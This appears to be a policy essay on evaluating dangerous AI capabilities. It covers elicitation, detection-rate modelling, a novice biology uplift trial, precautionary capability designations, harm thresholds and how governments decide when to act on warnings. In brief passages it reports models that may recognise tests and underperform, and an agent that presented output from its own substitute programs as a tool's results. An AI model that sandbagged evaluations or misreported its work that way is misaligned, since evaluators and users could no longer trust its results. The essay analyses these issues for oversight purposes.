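OpenAI's o3 model matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test, which is evidence of ability. Showing uplift, meaning that the model helps people do more, would require giving people the model and watching them work. Harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, what else they need and who might stop them, so a model that triples every attacker's chance of success causes no harm if nobody attacks.

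The British government made both an ability claim and an uplift claim in one announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It cautioned that AISI's results came from controlled tests and did not assess real-world risks. It also said that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them, which is an uplift claim and needs different evidence from the ability claim.

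### How tests miss an ability

A model seldom shows everything it can do on the first request. Testers have to draw out its abilities with better instructions, tools, extra attempts or further training, a process called elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only one testing configuration if it leaves out how they were elicited.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a test in which three models tried to break into a simulated online shop's network. All three failed when they worked alone and when they had a rough plan, but they succeeded with high accuracy when testers gave them part of the solution code. Whether the models were dangerous therefore depended on whether the likely attacker was a beginner or someone who could write that code.

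The same document describes a test that nearly went wrong by accident. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the model stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single short step. Its scores dropped below those of the older o3. Testers who had not noticed the change could have concluded that the new model was weaker.

Nobody knows how much elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that testers should put in as much effort as a motivated bad actor would, but concedes that a model's performance can always be improved further. AISI's results for Mythos Preview were still improving when the model reached its token limit. Developers can at least state how much effort they assumed an attacker would make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer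 a score of 75 per cent for tying its elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but noted that the developer had not said what it thought those resources were.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and argues that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities. They cannot prove such a limit, but a failed attempt by a strong team is still evidence of one, as with expert red-team campaigns. The paper also usefully distinguishes misuse from autonomous action. For misuse, testers need to find only the abilities that people could draw out, whereas a model acting by itself might use an ability that no tester had found.

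A correct test result can become outdated when people give a model new tools after its release. A model that fails a hacking test in March may pass it in June if someone has connected it to better software. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change.

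A test's questions can be too easy or too few. On 350 virology questions that OpenAI used, every model it tested, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40 per cent. Officials can no longer use such a test to learn when a model has reached that level. Testers put only ten questions from SecureBio's hardest test to ChatGPT agent, which answered four correctly, whereas o3 had averaged 1.5. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would still get two or fewer right about one time in six, and the testers might then see no improvement. They could also see an improvement where there is none, because a model no better than o3 would get four or more right about one time in 20.

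A model may also recognise that it is in a test and perform below its real ability.

### How tests raise false alarms

A model can score well because it has seen the answers, either in training or online. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT agent's web browsing could inflate its results this way. In an earlier report, o3 with browsing scored 43 per cent on questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Its score dropped when OpenAI did more to remove leaked answers.

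Test questions can also be easier than the real task. On a test of practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, every model OpenAI tested scored above 63 per cent, the 80th-percentile score among experts with PhDs. But seven specialists who each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent concluded that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgment. They thought the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. In a separate test, the agent could not run a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results. An automated grader that checked only the final answer might have counted this as a success.

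The most common mistake in claims about uplift is to choose the wrong comparison. Suppose 10 per cent of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 20 per cent with last year's free AI model and 21 per cent with a new one. The new model roughly doubles the success rate compared with the internet alone, but adds only one percentage point compared with the free model. A warning that the new model roughly doubles a novice's chances would be accurate, but it would mislead an official about what withdrawing the model would achieve.

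### A model of detection rates

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how testing can fall behind AI progress. It depends on three main assumptions:

1. A single number describes how dangerous an AI system is, and tests can be put in order along that scale.
2. Tests work better at some levels than at others. The detection rate measures how well they work at each level.
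3. Testers' estimate is the highest level they have detected. False alarms never happen, so the estimate is never above the true level.

If the detection rate is a constant k, the chance that testers find nothing in the top d levels of a system's ability is

e^(−k × d)

Testers would miss a one-level increase in danger about 14 per cent of the time at a rate of 2, and 61 per cent of the time at a rate of 0.5. Where the rate changes, k × d becomes the sum of each rate multiplied by the width of the band in which it applies.

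Bova and colleagues use the formula to measure two failures, bias and lag. Bias is the average gap between the estimate and the true level. Because the model has no false alarms, this bias is always an underestimate. Lag is how far AI progresses after crossing a danger threshold before testers detect it.

In one of their scenarios, danger runs from 0 to 10, rises by one level per period, and passes the threshold at 5. Two testing programmes have detection rates that differ by a factor of four. (The paper doesn't state the rates, but its results imply 2 and 0.5.) In another version, evaluators lack the resources to build new tests, so both rates drop to 0.1 above level 6. For the strong programme, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is then e^−(2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4), or 9 per cent. For the weak one it is e^−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4), or 41 per cent. The same formula gives the other figures:

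| Testing programme | Crossing still undetected at level 6 | At level 8 | At level 10 | Average estimate when the true level is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 14% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% | 9.5 |
| Weak throughout | 61% | 22% | 8% | 8.0 |
| Strong up to 6, then very thin | 14% | 11% | 9% | 6.4 |
| Weak up to 6, then very thin | 61% | 50% | 41% | 5.4 |

The third row shows that the two failures can occur separately. Testers in that row usually detect the crossing soon after it happens, but then greatly underestimate how far past the threshold the system has gone.

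The average delay in detecting a crossing can be misleading on its own. With weak testing throughout, testers detect crossings about 1.5 periods late on average, counting only those they detect. When testing thins out above level 6, the average falls to 1.27 periods, because testers now completely miss many of the crossings they would have caught late, and the average leaves those out. An agency should therefore publish its misses beside its average delay.

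Bova and colleagues also simulated different ways of spending money on tests. If evaluators build tests only for the level they think AI has reached, they underestimate progress by more each time, because each new estimate starts from one that was already too low. Evaluators who build tests only around a distant threshold may detect when AI crosses it but see no trend beforehand, which leaves governments little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between the two kinds of test. They also found that starting late is expensive, since evaluators must build the same tests in less time and know less about where to aim them. Competition between developers can produce a false sense of security. Early spending keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but if companies then cut back, the bias rises sharply just as the systems become dangerous.

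These conclusions are plausible, but no real data support them yet. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer a detection rate from published evaluations. They expect their assumptions to fail in practice, because real dangers don't lie on one scale and real tests raise false alarms. A model without false alarms also can't show when testing has become excessive, since every extra test improves the estimate.

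### The novice laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of uplift, the trial that Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and whose results virologists had predicted badly. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

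The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2 per cent) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent).

The other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers then combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut success by a quarter or more than doubled it, although the researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 85 per cent. They chose this analysis after completion rates proved low,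 so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

The novices' records help explain why the models helped them less than expected from the models' test scores. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices couldn't easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show what healthy cells and good technique look like.

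The trial doesn't refute warnings about later models, for several reasons:

- It was too small. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the rates they got, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, for example from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. An official who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should lower the chance of a doubling only from 50 to about 40 per cent.
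- It tested the models of mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the end.
- The AI users were beginners with four hours of training, and 40 per cent of them never gave a model an image to analyse. More practised users might have got more out of it.

Hong and colleagues themselves say that the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

The trial doesn't confirm those warnings either. A possible 1.4-fold improvement with older models doesn't show that newer ones help more, even if they score higher on written tests. The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The internet group had no AI, so the trial provides little evidence of what a new model would add for someone who already has a free one.

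The trial's clearest lesson is that officials should not treat a warning based only on test scores as evidence of uplift, however recent the model. The trial's result doesn't contradict the British announcement outright, since AI may help non-experts with particular steps without enabling them to complete a whole sequence.

### "Cannot rule out"

Developers sometimes treat a model as dangerous before they have shown that it is. In July 2025 OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology under its own safety rules, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several seemingly minor improvements could together take a model across.

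Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. These included refusing suspicious requests and sending some to experts for review. OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording in its documentation for GPT-5.

The warning about hacking developed much faster. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber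 capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had led the company to believe that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

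Both designations are warnings with a deliberately low alarm threshold, which accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. To see what this does to the meaning of a designation, suppose that 20 of 100 models are truly above a capability threshold and that two developers with the same tests classify all of them:

| Developer's rule | Dangerous models designated | Harmless models designated | Chance that a designated model is dangerous | Chance that an undesignated model is dangerous |
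|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designate on firm evidence | 10 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 83% | 11% |
| Designate unless the danger can be ruled out | 19 of 20 | 30 of 80 | 39% | 2% |

Under the precautionary rule, a government should treat a designation as a sign that the danger is a serious possibility, not as a finding that it exists. It should also be more reassured than usual when the developer makes no designation, provided the developer applies its rule consistently, even when that would delay an important product.

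A developer can truthfully say it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability in any model that nobody has tested properly. An official therefore needs to know whether the developer has evidence that the model is near the threshold or simply lacks a good test. OpenAI gave some evidence in both cases, such as the gradual improvement in biology and the sudden advance in Astra's test results. It gave no probabilities, so an official could ask for them, and ask which test would settle the matter and when the result is due.

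By OpenAI's account, the Astra warning was a hit. The biology warning remains unresolved, even though the novice trial took place at about the same time and included OpenAI models. OpenAI had claimed only that the danger was possible, and the trial can't rule that out because it would probably have missed a doubling of the odds. Both designations concern ability or uplift, not whether anyone will attack.

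Even a correct designation can disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop a task, even one unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Proposals for common thresholds

A government can't easily compare one company's designation with another's, because each company writes its own thresholds. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, collected the companies' wording on hacking. Shortened, some of it looks like this:

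| Developer | What puts a model over the threshold | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not stated |
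| Google DeepMind | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | It gives a moderately skilled person material help in finding and exploiting valuable new flaws | Other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | No threshold for hacking since February 2026 | None |

The baseline in the last column can determine the result. Suppose that free AI models already add nine units of expected harm and a new model would add one more. Expected harm would then be ten units higher than in a world without generative AI, but only one unit higher than with the other public tools alone.

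That one unit is the new model's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what would happen anyway. A government needs this figure to judge what withdrawing a single model would achieve. It also needs a measure of how dangerous AI has become as a whole, because marginal risk doesn't show how small additions build up, as they can with jailbreak ratings.

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds based on expected harm. For each type of attack, an assessor multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the average damage, both with and without AI, and compares the results. In an invented example, 10,000 attempts a year with a 2 per cent success rate and $1 million of damage per successful attack cause $200 million of harm. If AI raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 4 per cent, the harm rises to $600 million, so AI adds $400 million. The assessor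 then adjusts this figure for how widely the developer releases the model.

This method deals with harm, which is what governments ultimately care about, but its inputs are very uncertain. The paper takes $500 billion as the yearly cost of cybercrime, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It compares added harm with legal limits such as the $1 billion for catastrophic damage in California's SB 53. An increase of that size is 0.2 per cent of the central estimate, too small to see in the yearly totals. Anterola and colleagues call their values illustrative, and they decline to propose a number for biology because the evidence is too thin. For AI that automates AI research, they would watch instead for a model that breaks the established trend in AI progress.

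Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which the probability of each depends on the ones before it. For phishing, one part might cover how convincing an AI-written message is, and another how many people the attacker can reach. Analysts can update one part with new evidence and see how the overall risk changes. The network makes disagreements easier to locate, but someone still has to supply the probabilities, and many would come from the same imperfect tests.

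For now, thresholds based on ability are easier to apply, since someone can run a test and get an answer. They would be much easier to compare if every developer had to state the baseline, the date and the effort its testers put into elicitation. Outsiders would also need to check the answers. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and at the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They judge that the two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

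*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) suggests allowing for incomplete elicitation by setting thresholds below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Under Bova and colleagues' formula, if testing is weak and the threshold is at level 5, where danger begins, there is a 61 per cent chance that testers still haven't noticed the crossing when a model reaches level 6. Setting the threshold at level 4 reduces that chance to 37 per cent. But the lower threshold would also impose safeguards on models between levels 4 and 5, which aren't yet dangerous, and interrupt people using them for ordinary work.

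## How strong a warning must be before a government acts

A government can decide whether a warning is strong enough to act on by comparing the harm that acting would prevent with the burden it would impose, as when choosing a threshold for safeguards. The government seldom needs to be certain that the warning is correct. If a measure imposes little burden and the possible loss is large, the government should act even on warnings that will usually prove false.

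### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the danger is real. If the probability of the danger is p, the measure prevents p × L on average, so it is worth taking when

p × L > C

or, in other words, when p is greater than C ÷ L. The 20 per cent threshold for salting icy roads came from this rule ($1,000 ÷ $5,000).

For an AI example, suppose an attack would cause a loss of £1 billion, and a measure costing £1 million would halve that loss. The measure would prevent £500 million of losses if the attack happened, so the government should take it if the chance of the attack is above 1 in 500, or 0.2 per cent.

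L is the loss that the measure would prevent, which can be much smaller than the whole loss. If attackers could get the same help from eight other models, suspending one model might prevent only 1 per cent of the £1,000 million loss, or £10 million. If the suspension cost £1 million, the chance of the attack would have to be above 10 per cent to justify it.

The probability p is the probability that a release is dangerous, given the warning. If one release in 1,000 is dangerous, the probability before any warning is 0.1 per cent, which is too low to justify the £1 million measure. A flag from the test with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises it to 1.8 per cent, which is high enough even though most flags are false.

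### The best alarm threshold

The rule also determines how strong the evidence must be. The government should act when the likelihood ratio of the evidence is at least

odds against the danger before the warning × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

In the example, a false alarm costs £1 million, the price of the wasted measure. A miss costs £499 million, which is the £500 million that the measure would have prevented, less the £1 million saved by not taking it. With odds of 999 to 1 against the danger, the required ratio is 999 × 1 ÷ 499, or about 2. Here are the results for other costs, if each measure would still prevent £500 million:

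| Cost of the measure | Act if the probability is above | Likelihood ratio needed if 1 release in 1,000 is dangerous | If 1 in 100 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 0.2% | 2 | 0.2 |
| £10 million | 2% | 20 | 2 |
| £50 million | 10% | 111 | 11 |
| £250 million | 50% | 999 | 99 |

A required ratio below 1 means the government should act even without a warning, and hold back only if it has good evidence of safety. A flag with a ratio of 18 would justify the £1 million measure at either base rate, but would justify the £50 million measure only if one release in 100 is dangerous.

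Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) explain in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that economists usually study choices between clear options with uncertain payoffs, while signal detection researchers study unclear evidence. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy faces both kinds of uncertainty, and so does an official deciding whether to act on a warning about AI.

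Finley's tornado forecasts show how the two approaches fit together. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the threshold that produces the most correct answers. Its distance from the point halfway between the two averages is the natural logarithm of the odds against the event, divided by d′. For Finley the odds were 54 to 1 and d′ was 2.06, so the threshold is 1.94 standard deviations beyond halfway. But this treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If they aren't, the odds must first be divided by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Finley's actual threshold, 0.91 beyond halfway, would have been the best one if missing a tornado was about eight times as bad as a false alarm. Any agency with an alarm threshold has in effect decided how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if it has never written that down.

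### What the rule assumes

The rule breaks down if the loss has no upper limit, because any probability above zero then justifies any cost. Someone could claim that a model has a one in a trillion chance of ending civilisation, count all future generations as part of the loss, and demand the entire national budget. The same reasoning supports the opposite demand, since delaying AI might have a one in a trillion chance of preventing a discovery that would have saved civilisation. Nobody can tell which of these chances is larger. An official should therefore not base a decision on a probability that no evidence could distinguish from zero. Officials should still take seriously a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, or even a much smaller one if the estimate has evidence behind it. Nuclear regulators routinely deal with chances of a few in a million.

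A government can sometimes decide whether to act with only a rough probability. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. Suppose the outbreak would cause a loss of $1 trillion and a measure would halve it. The measure would be worth $25 million if the probability were 0.005 per cent and $5 billion if it were 1 per cent. Anywhere in that range, it would be worth adopting at a cost of $10 million but not at $10 billion. The government needs a better estimate only if the measure costs between $25 million and $5 billion.

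The rule also doesn't account for who pays, so a measure can satisfy it and still be unfair to those people. When a government suspends a model, the developer and its customers lose money immediately and know it, while the people the suspension protects may never learn that they were in danger. Compensating those who lose money would make the measure fairer and put the cost in a public budget, where officials are less likely to overlook it.

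Officials care about blame as well as harm. If a minister expects ten times as much blame for an unnecessary shutdown as its cost justifies, the minister will treat the £1 million measure as if it cost £10 million, and will wait until the probability reaches 2 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. After a disaster, the same minister may fear another miss so much that almost any warning seems strong enough. Officials are less likely to let either fear set the threshold if they agree on the costs of both errors before a warning arrives.

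Finally, the rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can often wait and learn more. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and a measure costing £20 million would prevent a loss of £500 million. Acting now is worth £50 million − £20 million = £30 million on average. In a month, a test will show for certain whether the danger is real. The government could then act only if it is, but by that time the measure might no longer work:

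| Choice | Chance that acting in a month would still work | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Not needed | £30 million |
| Wait for the test | 50% | £23 million |
| Wait for the test | 80% | £38 million |
| Spend £2 million on preparations, then wait | 90% | £41 million |

Waiting is better than acting now if the measure has more than a 64 per cent chance of still working in a month. If the measure cost only £2 million, that chance would have to be above 96 per cent, so there is much less reason to delay a cheap measure. Preparing and then waiting gives the best result in this example, because the government can still act later without paying for the whole measure now.

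### Act early, wait, or build defences

The International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting. AI's abilities can advance suddenly, so a government that waits for clear proof of a danger may be too late to prevent it. But if it acts on thin evidence, it may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. The report leaves the choice to governments.

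In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argue for acting early. They believe that AI is likely to cause human extinction on the present course, and they want governments to build and eventually use an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Part of their argument doesn't depend on their view of extinction. Someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary today might still want governments to be able to order one, and governments couldn't set up the international agreements and AI chip monitoring in the middle of an emergency.

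The main objection is that preparations on this scale are expensive and could themselves do harm. A system able to stop AI development worldwide could also stop it because of a false alarm, or give too much power to whoever controls it. Barnett and Scher concede that an Off Switch would be difficult to build and would delay AI's benefits, and they see a moderate risk that it would lock in a bad political order. Their argument for building the ability to halt is stronger than their argument for eventually halting, which depends on a high probability of catastrophe that many experts dispute.

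In *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues for waiting. He thinks innovators should be free to try new things unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. He argues that basing policy on worst cases will prevent the best cases from happening. Early rules may also target the wrong danger, favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and outlast the reasons for them. President Trump's reluctance to bind his government in advance is similar to this position.

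Waiting works well for harms that start small and can be repaired, because regulators learn from each case, but it works badly if the first clear case is a catastrophe. Some rules are also easy to undo. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest training runs, and his successor revoked the order 15 months later. An act of Congress would have been harder to repeal, which is a reason to start with measures that are easy to reverse.

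In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, and that governments should prefer measures that help whichever forecast is right. They consider trying to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands a fragile approach, because a single leak can defeat it. They favour resilience instead, which includes strengthening the defences that an attacker would still have to get past, such as email filters against phishing and secure software against hacking.

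The cost-loss rule shows why this approach is attractive. If a hospital spends £1 million on repairing its systems and avoids £1.5 million of damage from ordinary hackers, the repairs pay for themselves even if there is no chance of an AI attack. But Barnett and Scher reply that some technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is therefore the best starting point for ordinary cyberattacks, but a much less complete answer to engineered diseases.

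### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with influenza, and one died after leaving his sickbed for an overnight march. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency responsible for epidemics, found that he and three others had swine flu. Experts believed that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people, including half a million Americans. Almost nobody under 50 had any immunity.

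Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, tell what happened next, in a study that the US health secretary requested. By March, investigators had found 13 sick men and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but no spread beyond the base. The CDC's advisory committee met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent, but they regarded such figures as personal judgments and didn't state them. (Few expected a virus as deadly as the one in 1918.)

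The warning became stronger as it moved up through the government, although the evidence did not. Three days after the meeting, the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memorandum describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that there would be a major epidemic and that projections showed a million American deaths. Mathews had asked for the probability, and an official had answered "unknown". Mathews reasoned that it must be greater than zero, and that no politician could later tell voters the government had known about the danger but thought a 2 or 5 per cent chance too low to act on.

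Reuel Stallones, a member of the advisory committee, later explained its logic with a table of four outcomes. The public would be healthy in three of them, and avoidable harm occurred only if a pandemic came and there was no vaccination programme. This table assigns no cost to a false alarm, and under the cost-loss rule, a measure with no cost is justified at any probability above zero.

In March, President Ford announced the programme to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccinations began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people received one. Investigators found only one further case that they couldn't trace directly to pigs, in Missouri. Doctors then reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in some vaccinated people. The estimated risk of the syndrome was about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million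 vaccinations would lead to about 380 cases and 20 deaths. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

The committee itself estimated that a pandemic was unlikely, so the lack of one doesn't prove that the decision in March was wrong. If vaccination would have prevented 10,000 deaths in a pandemic, then even with a 2 per cent chance of one, it would have prevented 200 deaths on average, for about $135 million. A government might reasonably have paid that, especially as nobody on the committee knew of the risk of paralysis.

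#### One decision instead of several

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize Sencer for combining manufacturing the vaccine, planning its distribution and vaccinating everyone into a single decision with a two-week deadline. Only manufacturing was that urgent, because the makers needed to secure eggs in which to grow the virus. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to use it.

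One committee member, Russell Alexander, had asked when the government should switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine, but nobody answered him. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Without such a trigger, Ford had no reason to reconsider in July or August, since his advisers could still truthfully tell him that a pandemic was possible.

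Sencer's staff had considered a stockpile but rejected it because infection causes illness within days, a vaccine takes two weeks to work, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country in that time. Sencer and Donald Millar, who had helped to run the programme, defended the decision with the same argument in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They maintained that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, but accepted that starting vaccination on the evidence from Fort Dix was open to serious question. They also admitted that making the programme a presidential initiative had made it harder to change or stop.

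The figures give Sencer some support. State officials who doubted the need for mass vaccination told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed it within two months of a new outbreak. But even in its busiest reported week, the programme vaccinated only 6.4 million people, and at that pace it would have needed 33 weeks to reach all 213 million Americans. A visible epidemic would have created more urgency, but probably not enough to make vaccination four times as fast, as the officials' estimate required. Vaccinating from a stockpile might therefore have come too late for many people. Neustadt and Fineberg make a stronger case about the missing trigger, because a government that starts vaccinating early also needs to know when to stop.

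They also recommend listing a programme's practical assumptions before approving it. Sencer's plan depended on one dose per person being enough and on the manufacturers cooperating. Children turned out to need two doses, and the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits. An AI order depends on similar assumptions, for example that a developer can tell which of its users are foreign.

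### Graded and reversible responses

A government can avoid an all-or-nothing decision by preparing several responses of increasing strength. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of £1,000 million, and officials have three options:

| Response | Cost | Loss prevented if the danger is real | Choose it if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require test results and closer monitoring | £0.05 million | £50 million | 0.1% |
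| Limit the model to approved users | £5 million | £300 million | 2% |
| Suspend the model | £50 million | £600 million | 15% |

The last column compares each response with the one before it. Suspension costs £45 million more than limiting access and prevents £300 million more in harm, so the probability must be above 15 per cent to justify it. If officials compared suspension only with doing nothing, they would choose it at any probability above 8.3 per cent. But at 9 per cent, the average net benefit is £4 million for suspension and £22 million for limiting access. Sencer's memorandum offered weaker options, but none was to order the vaccine for everyone and decide later whether to use it.

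The evidence a government requires should depend on how easily a mistake can be undone, as well as on how much harm it would do. Anthropic's customers got Fable 5 back after 18 days, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. A government can therefore reasonably demand less evidence for delaying the release of weights by two weeks than for banning a model permanently.

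An expiry date makes an order easier to reverse, because the restriction ends unless an official renews it and gives reasons. The order has to last long enough to complete the tests that would settle the matter. If a test takes three weeks, a 14-day order will end before the test does, and officials may get used to renewing it automatically.

Agreeing on triggers in advance also lets the developer know what to expect and gives the minister less reason to fear blame, since everyone accepted the rule. But a developer can learn to stay just below a published trigger, and no list covers every danger. Officials therefore need some power to act when no trigger applies, preferably for a short period and with published reasons.

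### Four proposals compared

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers should help define the triggers. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. One claim might be that the model can't help a person without cyber-security training find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report immediately, within 24 hours at most. A government agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

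This trigger would catch near misses and jailbreaks before anyone came to harm. The low threshold makes sense for reports, which take little effort, but would be too low for a suspension. The scheme's weak point is that a developer whose original document makes few or vague claims would have little to report, so the agency would need the power to reject a poor document. Ortega's proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would miss dangerous models that a company uses only internally.

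In a study published by RAND, Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. They also call for fast, flexible containment measures and safe channels for employees to report concerns. Rehearsals are especially useful because they can expose an unworkable trigger before a real emergency does. But the recommendations leave the hardest part, choosing the criteria, to governments.

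China has adapted its general system for emergencies to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that official guidelines from September 2025 set four levels of severity and four phases of work: preventing emergencies, watching for them, responding, and rebuilding afterwards. A separate voluntary framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, adds "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on its development or release.

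The yellow line gives officials time to prepare before a model becomes unacceptably dangerous. But Zhang and colleagues note that China's existing rules deal more with harmful content and security than with catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold. The EU's code of practice has a related requirement that developers define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when their models will pass it.

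In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado set out criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The criteria classify each incident as "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". Three kinds of event lead to immediate escalation even without confirmed harm: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and Machado explain that a developer may see the theft of a model's weights but not what the thieves do next, so waiting for proof of harm could mean acting too late.

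In the trial, ten cases were assessed against the criteria: five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. Two of the escalated cases, involving deepfakes and psychological harm, qualified only because the criteria allow assessors to combine many small incidents with a common cause.

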